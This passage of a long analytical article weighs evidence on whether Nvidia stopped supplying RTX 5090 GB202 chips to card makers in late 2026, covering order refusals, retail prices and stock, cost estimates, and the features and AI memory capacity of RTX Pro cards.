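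It also does not confirm where the chips went. A card maker knows when its orders fail but generally can't see what Nvidia does with the parts instead, so MEGAsizeGPU's claim about RTX Pro still rests on other evidence.

### The RTX 5070 Ti in January 2026

Nvidia had a very similar dispute nine months earlier over a cheaper card, the 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti, which has a list price of $749, and the outcome is now fairly clear. The original report came from the YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed, and TechSpot published the written version. The channel had asked card makers for samples of the 5070 Ti. Asus, Nvidia's largest card maker, replied that it had none because supply was short and it had moved its models to end-of-life status, and it confirmed this when the channel asked again. Hardware Unboxed then checked with Australian retailers, who had heard nothing about end of life but could no longer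 buy the card from distributors.

Nvidia responded through the German site Hardwareluxx, in an exchange reproduced in Notebookcheck's *Asus confirms RTX 5070 Ti is now discontinued* (2026). Asked generally what the memory market meant for GeForce, Nvidia replied that demand was strong, memory was constrained and "we continue to ship all GeForce SKUs" (SKUs are individual products). Fisher's answer in October had the same three parts: a shortage, an effort to overcome it and a promise to keep shipping. Nvidia gave no volumes on either occasion.

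Asus then changed its story twice. It first told Hardware Unboxed that it was "streamlining some models" because of limited chip supply, and that Nvidia had no plan to discontinue the card. It later said in its *Public Statement to Clarify Recent Reports* that it had not discontinued the card, that a press representative might have given incomplete information, and that memory shortages had temporarily affected production. TechSpot (2026) later wrote that Nvidia had pushed Asus into the retraction. Asus has not confirmed that, but the episode would give any card maker a good reason to stay anonymous, as der8auer's source did.

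The original claim may have been too strong. PC Gamer's *Asus and MSI have now both clarified the RTX 5070 Ti* reported that contacts at Asus's division for Europe, the Middle East and Africa said they had heard nothing about an end-of-life decision, and that MSI said it had no plan to end any card. TweakTown's *ASUS reportedly planning to decrease RTX 5070 Ti supply* relayed a less drastic rumour that Asus would keep a few mainstream RTX 5070 Ti models and put more of its supply into the RTX 5080, which fits the talk of "streamlining".

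The card did survive. Its American prices over the following months were as follows.

| Date | Price | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $730 | Cheapest in stock |
| Mid-January 2026 | $830 | Cheapest in stock |
| February 2026 | $1,000 | Cheapest in stock |
| 25 June 2026 | $899 | Promotion at Newegg |
| 6 October 2026 | $1,099 | Promotion at Newegg |
| 23 November 2026 | $1,199 | Promotion at Best Buy |

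The first three prices come from TechSpot (2026), a survey of ten countries that compared November with February. The June price is from a sponsored Tom's Hardware post, *Want an RTX 5070 Ti?* (2026). In *Buy an Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti 16GB for only $1099*, Shields (2026) called the October price the lowest since July for that Gigabyte model. The November offer, from Kampman's *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti* (2026), was for an Asus card. Retailers had almost no stock in January, so Asus almost certainly built more cards after saying it would not.

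Nvidia's statement that it was still shipping the card was therefore true, but it was a poor guide to the prices and supply buyers would face. The lowest US price for an RTX 5070 Ti rose by 37% in three months, and retailers told TechSpot that new deliveries were extremely limited. Memory costs explain only part of the price increase, since the 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti rose by about $190 on average across the ten countries over the same period, while the 12 GB RTX 5070 rose by about $70.

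A cut in supply is the most likely reason for the rest, but the reported end of a rebate scheme is another possible one. Club386's *In-stock Nvidia GeForce RTX 5070 Ti hits $1,000* refers to an earlier der8auer video about the scheme, under which Nvidia had allegedly paid card makers to keep some models near list price. Losing the rebate would raise prices even if supply were unchanged, but it would not explain why distributors had nothing to sell.

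Supply then improved somewhat. Soon after the retraction, Asus, MSI and Gigabyte offered Hardware Unboxed review samples, and the channel obtained nine cards, though two months after the dispute TechSpot still blamed Nvidia for restricting supply. By June the card was available for $899, about 20% above list price. The rise since then is weak evidence about this card in particular, because prices went up across the market. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that graphics card prices overall rose 35% in three months.

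Gigabyte's chief executive, Eddie Lin, said in January that Nvidia keeps selling cards in every price segment but reduces the share of segments that bring in less revenue per gigabyte of memory, according to HotHardware's *ASUS, Gigabyte And NVIDIA Clarify GeForce RTX 5070 Ti And 5060 Ti*. Under such a policy, a card can become very scarce without reaching end of life, and a denial like Fisher's would still be accurate.

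The precedent is a weaker guide to whether the RTX 5090 will recover as the RTX 5070 Ti did. The RTX 5070 Ti shares its chip with the RTX 5080, so Nvidia could move chips between them without taking any away from gamers. If Nvidia withholds GB202 from the RTX 5090 and its Chinese versions, the chips leave the GeForce line, and gamers would get them back only if Nvidia gave up professional sales.

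## Whether card makers can still order RTX 5090 chips

Card makers should still be able to order GB202 chips for the RTX 5090 unless Nvidia has reserved them all for RTX Pro cards, as MEGAsizeGPU claimed. In that case, their orders should fail even if the 5090 hasn't formally reached end of life. Nvidia's order book isn't public, but a card maker and a cooler supplier have described how orders looked to them in October, and shop listings give some idea of how many cards went on sale.

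### How a card maker places an order

Nvidia normally sells the card maker the chip and its memory as a set, according to Wccftech's *RTX 50 Series Supply Crisis Explained*. The card maker ships the finished cards in bulk from its warehouse to distributors, who sell them to shops.

Sources disagree on whether Nvidia still supplies memory with its chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia stopped in late 2025, which left card makers to find their own memory in a tight market. Wccftech's industry sources denied any major change, and HWCooling relayed the view of the leaker MEGAsizeGPU that the bundling had not ended, at least for the card makers the leaker hears from. The arrangement may differ between companies. For the RTX 5090, the most direct evidence is der8auer's account, in which the card maker ordered the chips and memory together.

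A card maker that can't order a kit of chip and memory may not know whether Nvidia has no GB202 chips to spare for GeForce or has the chips but lacks the memory. If card makers bought their own memory, a refusal would be much stronger evidence that Nvidia had no chips to spare.

Cards in shops come from kits that Nvidia delivered weeks or months earlier, because assembly and shipping take time. As an invented example, a card maker might hold six weeks' worth of kits and need five weeks to get a finished card into a shop. If Nvidia's last delivery came on 10 October, new RTX 5090s would keep arriving in shops until about 26 December. Card makers' orders fail long before the last cards sell, so a card maker's account from October is better evidence of whether they can still order chips than shop listings from the same month.

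### What the card maker and the cooler supplier reported

Besides the refused orders and the missing end-of-life notice, Schräer (2026) reports in *GeForce RTX 5090*, an article for the German site Hartware, that it was unclear whether or when ordering would resume, and that the card maker had still been able to reorder in earlier shortages. According to TweakPC, card makers could previously place an order and wait for a later delivery, but could no longer do so.

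Nvidia's reported refusal to take orders even for later delivery is the most informative part of the account, because small or late deliveries would be nothing new. Early in 2026, Notebookcheck reported that a German retailer could not get the higher-end RTX 50 cards from its distributor at all. Noctua, an Austrian maker of fans and coolers, wanted to make its own RTX 5090, but according to TweakTown there weren't enough GB202 chips. In an ordinary shortage, a supplier has good reason to keep taking orders, since they require little of it and show how much its customers want. Refusing them suggests that Nvidia either did not know when it could supply the kits or did not intend to.

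A less dramatic explanation is that Nvidia paused orders for the desktop kit while it set a new price, as a supplier may do when its own costs are rising. Such a pause would produce exactly what the card maker described, and it should last weeks rather than months. In late October the laptop maker XMG raised the price of an RTX 5090 model and blamed "substantial price increases for upcoming GPU shipments". TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 stock is looking shakier by the day* treated this as a further sign of trouble for the card. The increase is poor evidence about GB202, because the laptop RTX 5090 uses a smaller chip, GB203, the same design as in the desktop RTX 5080. But it does indicate that prices for Nvidia's graphics hardware were moving that month.

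der8auer also heard from a company that makes coolers for graphics cards. Two of its customers had sharply reduced their forecast orders of RTX 5090 coolers for the first quarter of 2027, compared with the third quarter of 2026. For the second quarter of 2027, the supplier had no orders at all. Every card needs a cooler, so these forecasts are a reasonable guide to how many cards the two customers expected to build.

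The forecasts fit a steep fall in production better than a complete halt. The two customers still wanted some coolers in the first quarter, which they would not need if they expected to have no kits. They may have had kits left to use up, or expected a small further supply. The empty second quarter looks worse, but it was still five months away when the video appeared. It is hard to tell whether the gap is unusual without knowing how far ahead these customers normally order. Schräer likewise warns that the forecasts do not prove that the card has been discontinued for good or that there is a general stop on orders.

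The evidence is also narrow. Both accounts come through der8auer, and they cover only two or three companies, because the card maker may be one of the cooler supplier's two customers. Some headlines implied a wider problem. Schilling wrote in *GeForce RTX 5090*, on Hardwareluxx, that "AIBs", in the plural, could not order the chips. Schräer was more careful, writing that at least one card maker was affected and that the others' situation was unknown.

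Even so, the card maker's account deserves more weight than the leakers' posts. It describes the company's own failed orders. It also mentions the lack of an end-of-life notice, which a source trying to support the more dramatic version of the rumour would probably have left out.

### Prices and stock from August to November 2026

Evidence from shops is much more plentiful but harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 ships in bizarre 8-motherboard bundle* reported that by early August the card was being sold together with eight motherboards. A shop can impose terms like that only when buyers far outnumber cards. The prices below are from the following months.

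| Date | Seller | Price | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Cheapest in Germany | Over €5,200 | Listed |
| 14 September | Cheapest in the US | Over $5,000 | Listed |
| 24 September | Walmart | $4,299.99 | Sold out |
| 10 October | Best Buy | $8,044.99 to over $9,000 | Four models |
| 17 October | Amazon | $8,500 | Listed |
| 8 November | Amazon | $7,679.80 | One model |
| 15 November | Newegg | From $6,599 | 21 models |

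The German price was about two and a half times the list price of €2,099, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). The table mixes the lowest prices across a whole country with prices at single shops, so it shows only a rough trend.

Much of the price rise came before the leak. By mid-September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reported third-party sellers asking as much as $9,500. Lilly published the Best Buy prices only about eight hours after hongxing2020's post, so the rumour had little time to affect them. Nvidia may already have been cutting supply by then, since it introduced the RTX PRO 5500 in the same month, but higher demand may also explain the rise.

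There are signs of strong demand. In September, TweakTown reported in *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) that companies were buying gaming cards to run AI. TechRadar later warned in a headline that the photos behind that story might be AI-generated. A video from China, which Schräer's site covered on 26 October, is better evidence. It shows people removing the chips and memory from retail RTX 5090s and rebuilding them for AI servers. Buyers like these can leave shops out of stock even if Nvidia hasn't reduced its deliveries.

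Walmart's sale shows how hard the two causes are to separate. TweakTown's *10,000 Walmart shoppers added a $4,299 RTX 5090 to their cart* (2026) reported that the retailer sold out of an MSI model during a promotion called GeForce Week. The 10,000 figure exaggerates how many people would have paid the going rate, because not everyone who adds a card to an online cart buys it and the price was at least $700 below the cheapest American listings of ten days earlier. Still, it suggests that a delivery of any size would sell out quickly at that price. The sale also shows that at least some cards were still reaching a large retailer about two weeks before the leak.

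Prices alone can't show whether Nvidia has cut the supply of RTX 5090 chips, because higher demand would also raise them. Sales figures would help, since the number of cards sold falls if Nvidia cuts supply and stays level or rises if only demand has grown, but neither Nvidia nor the card makers publish those figures for the RTX 5090.

An "out of stock" label can be misleading when the listing shows an old price. In a check of American shops on 8 November, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* found two cards unavailable at Newegg, at $5,099.99 and $5,899.99, and two more at B&H, at $4,499.99 and $4,599.99. Only the most expensive card, an Asus at Amazon for $7,679.80, was available, as one would expect when some shops leave old prices on their pages after market prices rise. TechRadar's percentages for the price increase, which run from 125% at B&H to 284% at Amazon,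 therefore reflect the age of each listing more than differences between the shops.

The same applies to complete computers. HP's RTX 5090 desktop was out of stock at $7,999.99, only about $320 more than Amazon charged for the graphics card alone. At that price it would probably have sold out at almost any level of supply. Lenovo had no RTX 5090 desktops for sale either. Dell still sold two configurations, at $10,499.99 and $13,499.99, and the smaller companies Skytech and CLX sold theirs from $8,999.99. Some computer makers were evidently still receiving cards or had them in stock, and the shortage did not affect all makers equally.

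On 17 October, Tom's Hardware reported that several retailers had taken down their RTX 5090 listings and that the card was missing from Nvidia's own store. Removed listings are somewhat stronger evidence than sold-out ones that no more cards are coming, because a shop that expects another delivery normally keeps the page up. The retailers may have known that supply had ended, or they may have been reacting to the rumour.

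The card's absence from Nvidia's store is much weaker evidence. HotHardware's *The GeForce RTX 5080 And 5090 Founders Edition Removed From NVIDIA's Store* described the same absence in some regions around the beginning of 2026. Other companies' versions kept selling for months after the Founders Edition left those stores.

### Not discontinued, but not orderable

On the evening of 27 October, TweakPC reported in a headline that the RTX 5090 was nearing its end, according to an Nvidia partner. Within four hours, the site had changed the headline to say that the card was not discontinued but could not be ordered either (*Das Ende der Geforce RTX 5090*, 2026).

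The later headline describes a third possibility between the leakers' claims and Fisher's denial, in which Nvidia keeps the RTX 5090 in its range and gives card makers no notice, but supplies few or no kits for it. Schräer similarly distinguishes the card's official status from whether enough chips are available to build it.

Nvidia would have practical reasons not to formally discontinue the RTX 5090. In the chip industry, a discontinuation notice usually sets a date for final orders, and customers then tend to order as much as they can. Nvidia would have to fill or refuse those orders while short of parts. Without a notice, it can also resume supply if professional demand weakens, and it can keep its fastest gaming card on the price list at almost no cost. Nvidia may not have reasoned this way, but these incentives make the lack of a notice weak evidence that supply continues.

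Buyers have less reason than card makers to care about the distinction. During the dispute over the RTX 5070 Ti in January, Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5060 Ti 16GB aren’t EOL* argued that a card's official status means nothing if there is no stock. That goes slightly too far, because the RTX 5070 Ti did come back. A card maker that has received no end-of-life notice can keep its board designs and staff ready for the next delivery, but it would be foolish to do so after receiving one.

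This third reading fits the October evidence best, because Fisher and the card maker could both have told the truth. But it covers a brief pause, a cut that leaves only the largest card makers with kits, and a permanent stop that Nvidia never announces, which have very different consequences for anyone hoping to buy an RTX 5090 in 2027. The cooler forecasts point to a large cut rather than a permanent stop, but they cover only the first quarter and two customers.

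### Deliveries after October

New RTX 5090 cards were still reaching the market in mid-November. If Nvidia had stopped supplying kits for good, new cards should have stopped arriving over the following months. On 15 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported that Newegg was selling 11 of those models itself and that other sellers on its site were selling the rest. The 11 are stronger evidence of new supply, because Newegg probably received its stock recently, whereas an outside seller may be reselling a card bought months earlier. A week before the report, TechRadar had found that several of the cards Newegg sells directly were unavailable.

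The cheapest card at Newegg cost about 18% less than the cheapest one at Best Buy had on the day of the leak. Prices at different shops are not strictly comparable, but a fall would be surprising if dealers believed they were selling the last RTX 5090s. Panic may account for part of the October price.

This restock is evidence that the RTX 5090 had not already disappeared, but much weaker evidence that Nvidia was still supplying chips. Twenty-one models could mean thousands of cards or a few dozen, and given the delays in the earlier example, cards built from kits delivered before 10 October would still have been arriving in shops. A luxury RTX 5090 with crystal decoration from the card maker Galax, which TweakPC covered on 20 October, is also weak evidence of continued supply. Galax must have planned it well before the leak, and such an edition needs very few chips.

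Later in November, WinFuture's *Langsamer Tod der RTX-50-Serie* (2026), drawing on the Chinese trade forum Board Channels, reported that Nvidia was cutting deliveries of gaming chips by 20 to 30% from November 2026 to January 2027, after GeForce prices had eased slightly. Card makers were supposedly advising dealers to turn to older cards. Niederste-Berg's *Bericht aus der Lieferkette* also covered the reported cut and considered its effect on Christmas sales.

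If the report is accurate, Nvidia was still sending card makers most of their usual supply of gaming chips. But the figure covers all gaming chips, and the RTX 5090 presumably accounts for a small part of them. Nvidia could stop supplying RTX 5090 chips altogether and still cut total deliveries by no more than 30%, or it could maintain their supply and cut chips for cheaper cards. The report therefore makes a general cut in GeForce supply more likely, but it doesn't show what happened to GB202.

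New orders would be better evidence than further restocks. If the card maker in der8auer's account, or another, reported that Nvidia was accepting RTX 5090 kit orders again, the October refusal would look like a pause. If several large card makers reported the same refusal in the new year, a lasting stop would be much more likely. Shop stock will also become more informative with time, because kits delivered before the leak would be unlikely to account for a steady supply of new cards in February or March 2027.

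The chips' manufacture dates could provide a more direct test. Nvidia's graphics chips normally carry a code for the year and week they were made, which anyone who removes the cooler can read. Finding a GB202 made in November 2026 or later in a new RTX 5090 would refute the claim that all future supplies go to RTX Pro. An older date would be less conclusive, since Nvidia could still be delivering chips from storage.

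## Why a GB202 chip earns more in a professional card

If Nvidia is holding GB202 chips back from card makers, the most likely reason is that the same chip earns more in a professional card. Nvidia probably gains several thousand dollars for each chip it moves, though the figure depends heavily on what it pays for memory. The difference in launch prices, $1,999 for the RTX 5090 against about $8,500 for the RTX PRO 6000, overstates the gain because the RTX 5090 now sells for more than three times its launch price, the professional cards need far more memory, and Nvidia receives only part of the retail price.

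### What a chip earns at launch prices

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250* confirms that the RTX PRO 6000 launched at $8,565. TechRadar's *Nvidia's most expensive Blackwell card gets massive price cut* reported lower prices for early buyers, with pre-orders from $7,673 in 2025 and a price of $8,435 at the reseller Connection.

Nvidia does not publish its costs per card, so the rest of the comparison relies on estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* estimated that a GB202 chip could cost as little as $290 to make. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that a wafer costs $17,000 on TSMC's 4NP process, which is closely related to the 4N process used for the GB202. If each wafer holds 70 chips and 80% of them are good enough to sell, each sellable chip would cost about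 $304. The tables below use $300, which leaves out packaging and testing.

The best guide to the cost of the board and cooler is an unnamed card maker in Wccftech's *GPU Vendor Reveal The Reason For Higher NVIDIA RTX 50 Series Costs*. The card maker said that the chip and memory make up almost 80% of the cost of parts in an RTX 50 card. According to the article, an RTX 5080 can cost up to $900 to produce and sells for $1,000. In the same proportions, an RTX 5090 would cost about $1,800 to build, with $1,440 going to Nvidia for the chip and memory kit and $360 to everything else. The tables use the same $360 for the professional cards. Purely for illustration, they assume memory cost $5 per gigabyte at launch.

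| Card at launch | Price | Chip (est.) | Memory (est.) | Board and cooler (est.) | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $300 | $160 | $360 | $1,179 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $8,565 | $300 | $480 | $360 | $7,425 |

The professional card sold for 4.3 times as much as the RTX 5090 and left 6.3 times as much after parts. Card makers, distributors and shops take their margins from the amounts in the last column, and Nvidia also has to pay for chip design, drivers and support, so these amounts are not Nvidia's profit. An error in the estimated chip cost would not change the dollar difference between the two cards. If the chip cost $500 instead of $300, both amounts would fall by $200.

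Few people paid $1,999 for an RTX 5090 even in 2025, when a typical one cost $2,600 to $3,000. The cheapest pre-orders for the RTX PRO 6000 were already only 2.6 to 3 times that typical price. Nvidia still had good reason to prefer the professional card, yet it kept supplying the RTX 5090. A higher profit per chip helps only if enough people want the card, and the discounted pre-orders suggest that the RTX PRO 6000 was not in short supply, because resellers do not usually discount a new product that is scarce.

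### What it earns at autumn 2026 prices

Nvidia was asking $13,250 for the RTX PRO 6000 by June 2026. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU price almost doubles, reaching $16,000* (2026) later reported a price of $16,000 on Nvidia's own marketplace, 87% above the launch price, and TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000* reported the same increase. The card still cost $16,000 there in early November, according to HardverFokusz's *Megjelent az NVIDIA RTX PRO 5500 munkaállomás-kártya* (2026). 吳's *輝達傳停產 RTX 5090 旗艦遊戲卡 全力轉攻 AI 晶片市場* (2026) put the price at about $15,000 in October, but Nvidia's own listing is better evidence. For the RTX 5090, the table uses $6,599, the price of the cheapest model at Newegg in mid-November.

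Memory has become much more expensive, and this affects the professional cards most because they use 3 GB modules. *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026) reported in July that these modules cost two to three times as much as 2 GB ones. *Memory chips are now more expensive than compute chips* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that memory cost more than processors for the same area of silicon. The table assumes $40 for a 2 GB module and $100 for a 3 GB one, again only as an illustration.

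| Card and price | Price | Chip (est.) | Memory (est.) | Board and cooler (est.) | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, Newegg | $6,599 | $300 | $640 | $360 | $5,299 |
| RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia's marketplace | $16,000 | $300 | $3,200 | $360 | $12,140 |
| RTX PRO 5500, Chinese bulk orders | $11,400 | $300 | $2,800 | $360 | $7,940 |
| RTX PRO 5500, American reseller | $17,408 | $300 | $2,800 | $360 | $13,948 |

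The RTX PRO 6000 now leaves 2.3 times as much as the RTX 5090, down from 6.3 times at launch, but the gap in dollars has grown slightly, from about $6,200 to $6,800. The dollar gap matters more to a company with a limited number of chips, because each chip it puts in one card can't be sold in the other.

The RTX PRO 5500 matters more here because it uses the same grade of chip as the RTX 5090. Its American price is the least reliable in the table. HardverFokusz points out that the RTX PRO 6000 costs less despite having more cores and memory. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, puts the Chinese price at about $11,400 per card. That price is the better one to use because it applies to millions of cards.

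TechRadar calculated that the chip configuration of an RTX 5090 was worth about 5.7 times as much in the Chinese orders as in the gaming card. That overstates the current difference, because it compares an October 2026 price with a list price from January 2025. The multiple is 1.7 against the Newegg price and 1.4 against $8,044.99, the lowest price Lilly found for an RTX 5090 at Best Buy on the day of the leak.

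### Who keeps the street premium

The $6,599 goes to the shop, not to Nvidia. Nvidia sets the price of the kit it sells to the card maker, the card maker sets the price of the finished card, and the shop sets the price the public pays. When buyers outnumber cards, a shop with stock bought at the old price can keep the whole increase. The card maker can then charge more for its next delivery, and Nvidia more for its next kit, so the premium tends to reach the shop first and Nvidia later, if at all.

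Some of the extra money from higher graphics card prices has reached Nvidia. *Trois hausses de prix en un an chez NVIDIA* (Golberg, 2026) reported in July that the company had told card makers of a third price rise in less than a year for its kits of chip and memory. Part of each rise presumably covered Nvidia's own memory costs. Shops were profiting too. *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China* (Mujtaba, 2026) described Chinese shops stockpiling graphics cards ahead of further memory price rises. Stockpiling makes sense only if the shops expect to sell their old stock at the new price.

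Under the estimates above, Nvidia would have made about $980 on each RTX 5090 kit at launch ($1,440 less $460 for the chip and memory), and everyone else would have shared $199. How much it makes now depends on how far it has raised the kit price. If the companies between Nvidia and the Chinese buyers keep 15% of the price of an RTX PRO 5500, Nvidia would make about $6,230 on each card after paying for parts.

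| How much of the RTX 5090's leftover Nvidia gets | Nvidia's profit per RTX 5090 | Gain from using the chip in an RTX PRO 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| The same $980 as at launch | $980 | $5,250 |
| Half | $2,650 | $3,580 |
| All | $5,299 | $930 |

Walmart sold an MSI model for $4,299.99 in September, which makes the last row unlikely. If nobody in the chain lost money on it, MSI cannot have paid more than about $3,940 for the kit, which would have left Nvidia at most $3,000. The sale was part of a promotion, so somebody may have subsidised it, and Nvidia may have raised the kit price since. But on this evidence, Nvidia would have earned at least about $3,200 more by moving the chip to an RTX PRO 5500.

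The weakest point in the calculation is the price of memory. TweakTown assumes that component costs, especially memory, are the main reason the RTX PRO 6000 became so expensive. If memory explained the entire $7,435 rise since launch, each of the card's 32 modules would have gone up by $232, to about $247. At that price, and with 2 GB modules still costing 40% as much as these, Nvidia would earn about $2,100 from an RTX PRO 5500 in China and about the same from the Walmart card, so it would gain almost nothing by moving the chip. This is an extreme case, because Nvidia would not have widened its margin at all while demand far exceeded supply, but it shows that the advantage cannot be calculated from the two cards' prices alone.

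The RTX 5090 is expensive partly because it is scarce, and its price would fall if Nvidia supplied many more. The current street price therefore overstates what Nvidia could earn from another 100,000 gaming cards. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered millions of RTX PRO 5500s at roughly one price, so Nvidia could sell another 100,000 of those without lowering the price.

The professional card takes longer to bring in money. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told customers to expect samples of the RTX PRO 5500 in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. A chip in an RTX 5090 kit could have brought in money in October. But a delay of three or four months is small compared with a gain of thousands of dollars. The delivery dates also fit the timing of the reported shift, since Nvidia would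 need to set chips aside in autumn to deliver cards in winter.

### Lower-grade chips and the RTX PRO 5000

Even in the RTX PRO 5000, the least favorable case, a GB202 chip appears to earn more than in an RTX 5090. The card has only 110 active units, and the 48 GB version cost $4,569 at launch. Its 12 memory controllers appear to serve two 2 GB modules each, so the same assumptions give $240 for memory and leave $3,669, about three times the figure for the RTX 5090 at launch.

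At autumn prices, it is less certain that the RTX PRO 5000 leaves more money after memory costs than the RTX 5090. Its 24 memory modules would now cost $960, so it would have to sell for about $6,900 to match an RTX 5090 from Newegg. If its price has risen by 87%, as the RTX PRO 6000's has, it sells for about $8,500 and leaves 30% more than the RTX 5090. At its launch price, it would leave only a little over half as much as the RTX 5090. Even then, Nvidia's own profit could be higher on the RTX PRO 5000, because so much of the RTX 5090's price goes to other companies.

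However, Nvidia seldom has to make this choice. A chip good enough for an RTX 5090 earns more in an RTX PRO 5500, and the RTX PRO 5000 can use lower-grade chips that would earn Nvidia nothing in the gaming line. Nvidia gains most from the reported shift when the chips could go into an RTX PRO 5500 or 6000.

### Why professionals pay more

A company can sell nearly the same product at two prices only if the customers willing to pay more have a reason not to buy the cheaper version. Nvidia gives professional customers several reasons not to buy the RTX 5090.

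Memory capacity matters most for AI. Nvidia decides how much memory each GeForce card has, so a card maker can't offer an RTX 5090 with 96 GB, even though the chip supports it. A company that needs more than 32 GB on one card has to buy from the professional line.

The professional cards also have error-correcting memory. Stray radiation or an electrical fault occasionally changes a stored 0 to a 1, which in a game might discolour a pixel for a fraction of a second. In an engineering simulation that runs for days, the same error could spoil the result without anyone noticing. Error correction stores extra check bits so that the card can detect and repair such changes. All GDDR7 modules correct some errors internally, so the professional cards' advantage is smaller than it was with older memory.

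An RTX PRO 6000 can also work as several smaller cards, a feature Nvidia calls Multi-Instance GPU. According to TweakTown, it can run as four parts with 24 GB of memory each, two with 48 GB, or one with 96 GB. Each part has its own share of the memory and computing units, so one user's heavy job does not slow down another's. The RTX PRO 5500 splits into two parts of 42 GB, according to TechRadar. A company can use this feature to share one expensive card among several employees or customers, but it is of no use to someone playing a game.

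Professional drivers and support matter most to engineers, architects and film studios. Design software makers test their programs with particular RTX Pro cards and drivers and certify the combinations that work. An engineering firm may be willing to pay thousands of dollars extra to avoid a fault that stops twenty people from working. The certificates have little value to a company that only runs AI models.

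Servers cool tightly packed cards by pushing air through them from front to back. The fanless Server Edition of the RTX PRO 6000 suits that airflow. Most RTX 5090s have wide coolers that blow hot air around inside a desktop case, and only one or two fit comfortably in a machine. The RTX PRO 5500 comes with liquid cooling or a blower, a fan that pushes air out through the end of the card.

Nvidia also separates the two lines by contract. Since late 2017, the licence for its GeForce drivers has prohibited their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The restriction applies only to the software, but an RTX 5090 is of little use without the driver. Large cloud companies with legal departments and long-term relationships with Nvidia have good reason to comply, but a small firm with a few dozen cards has much less reason, and Nvidia would struggle to find it.

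Few of these features help gamers, so they have little reason to buy the more expensive card. Parvez (2026) notes in *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers* that the RTX PRO 6000 can beat the RTX 5090, but that Nvidia did not build it for gamers. TweakTown puts the RTX PRO 6000's computing performance about 19% higher on paper, which is not much for an extra $9,400 at November prices.

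### Which AI models fit in 96 GB but not in 32 GB

An AI language model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, and the card has to keep them in memory while it runs the model. The memory they take up is simple to calculate:

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, and can compress it to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of accuracy. The card's memory must also hold the text being processed. The table shows the largest model that fits if 15% of the memory goes to that text and other overheads.

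| Bits per parameter | RTX 5090 (32 GB) | RTX PRO 5500 (84 GB) | RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 billion | 36 billion | 41 billion |
| 8 | 27 billion | 71 billion | 82 billion |
| 4 | 54 billion | 143 billion | 163 billion |

Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per parameter. For each token of text, roughly a short word, it also stores about 0.33 MB of intermediate results, so 32,000 tokens need another 10.5 GB. The total of 80.5 GB fits on an RTX PRO 6000 and just fits on an RTX PRO 5500. It does not fit on an RTX 5090, which could not hold even the 35 GB that the parameters alone would take up at 4 bits each.

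Three RTX 5090s also have 96 GB between them, and software can divide a model among them. But the cards must then exchange data over the much slower connection through the motherboard, and together they can draw 1,725 W, nearly three times as much as one RTX PRO 6000. At launch prices, many buyers could accept these drawbacks because three RTX 5090s cost $5,997 and one RTX PRO 6000 cost $8,565. In mid-November 2026, three RTX 5090s cost about $19,800 at Newegg, while the professional card cost $16,000.

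The largest AI models are far too large for any of these cards to hold, and companies normally run them on data-centre accelerators. The RTX Pro cards are best suited to medium-sized models, which many companies use because they are cheaper to run.

### Demand for professional cards and servers

Nvidia benefits from the higher profit per chip only if enough professional customers buy the cards. The evidence of demand from 2025 is mixed. On Nvidia's August earnings call that year, Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, said that nearly 90 companies were adopting servers with RTX Pro cards and that the line could bring in billions of dollars. Kress had an interest in sounding optimistic, and a company can count as adopting the servers after buying only a few. According to Stan, Chinese companies showed little interest that year in the export-compliant RTX PRO 6000D because they hoped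 Washington would let them buy something better.

By 2026, the signs of demand were much stronger. Nvidia nearly doubled the price of the RTX PRO 6000 and kept it there for months, which it could hardly have done without plenty of buyers. In June, Tom's Hardware found the Server Edition at Newegg for $14,999, when Nvidia was asking $13,250 for the workstation versions. Some of the Newegg listings came from third-party sellers, so they are only a rough guide to what server builders pay.

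Chinese buyers have ordered more than six million RTX PRO 5500 cards, according to Reuters' sources, who said that Nvidia could make no more than three million worldwide in 2027. Nvidia has warned buyers that it cannot guarantee to fill the orders, and one source said that its partners might receive only 5 to 10% of what they had asked for. The buyers mainly want the cards for inference, which means running trained models to answer users' requests. Inference generally needs less computing power than training.

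The orders for six million cards probably exaggerate real demand. A company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to order ten times what it needs, and it may cancel the excess if supply improves. But even a tenth of these orders would be 600,000 cards, and Nvidia would need about 8,600 wafers to make them if every chip were usable. Nvidia could therefore sell many more RTX PRO 5500s even if most of the orders were not serious.

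Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia would deliver only tens of thousands of the new cards over the next few months. One per cent of the orders is about 64,000 cards, which need chips from fewer than 1,000 wafers. One might expect more cards if Nvidia had already moved its whole GB202 supply to RTX Pro. The remaining chips could be going into the RTX PRO 6000, production of the new card could be starting slowly, or a shortage of something other than chips could be limiting production.

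### AI buyers who want the RTX 5090

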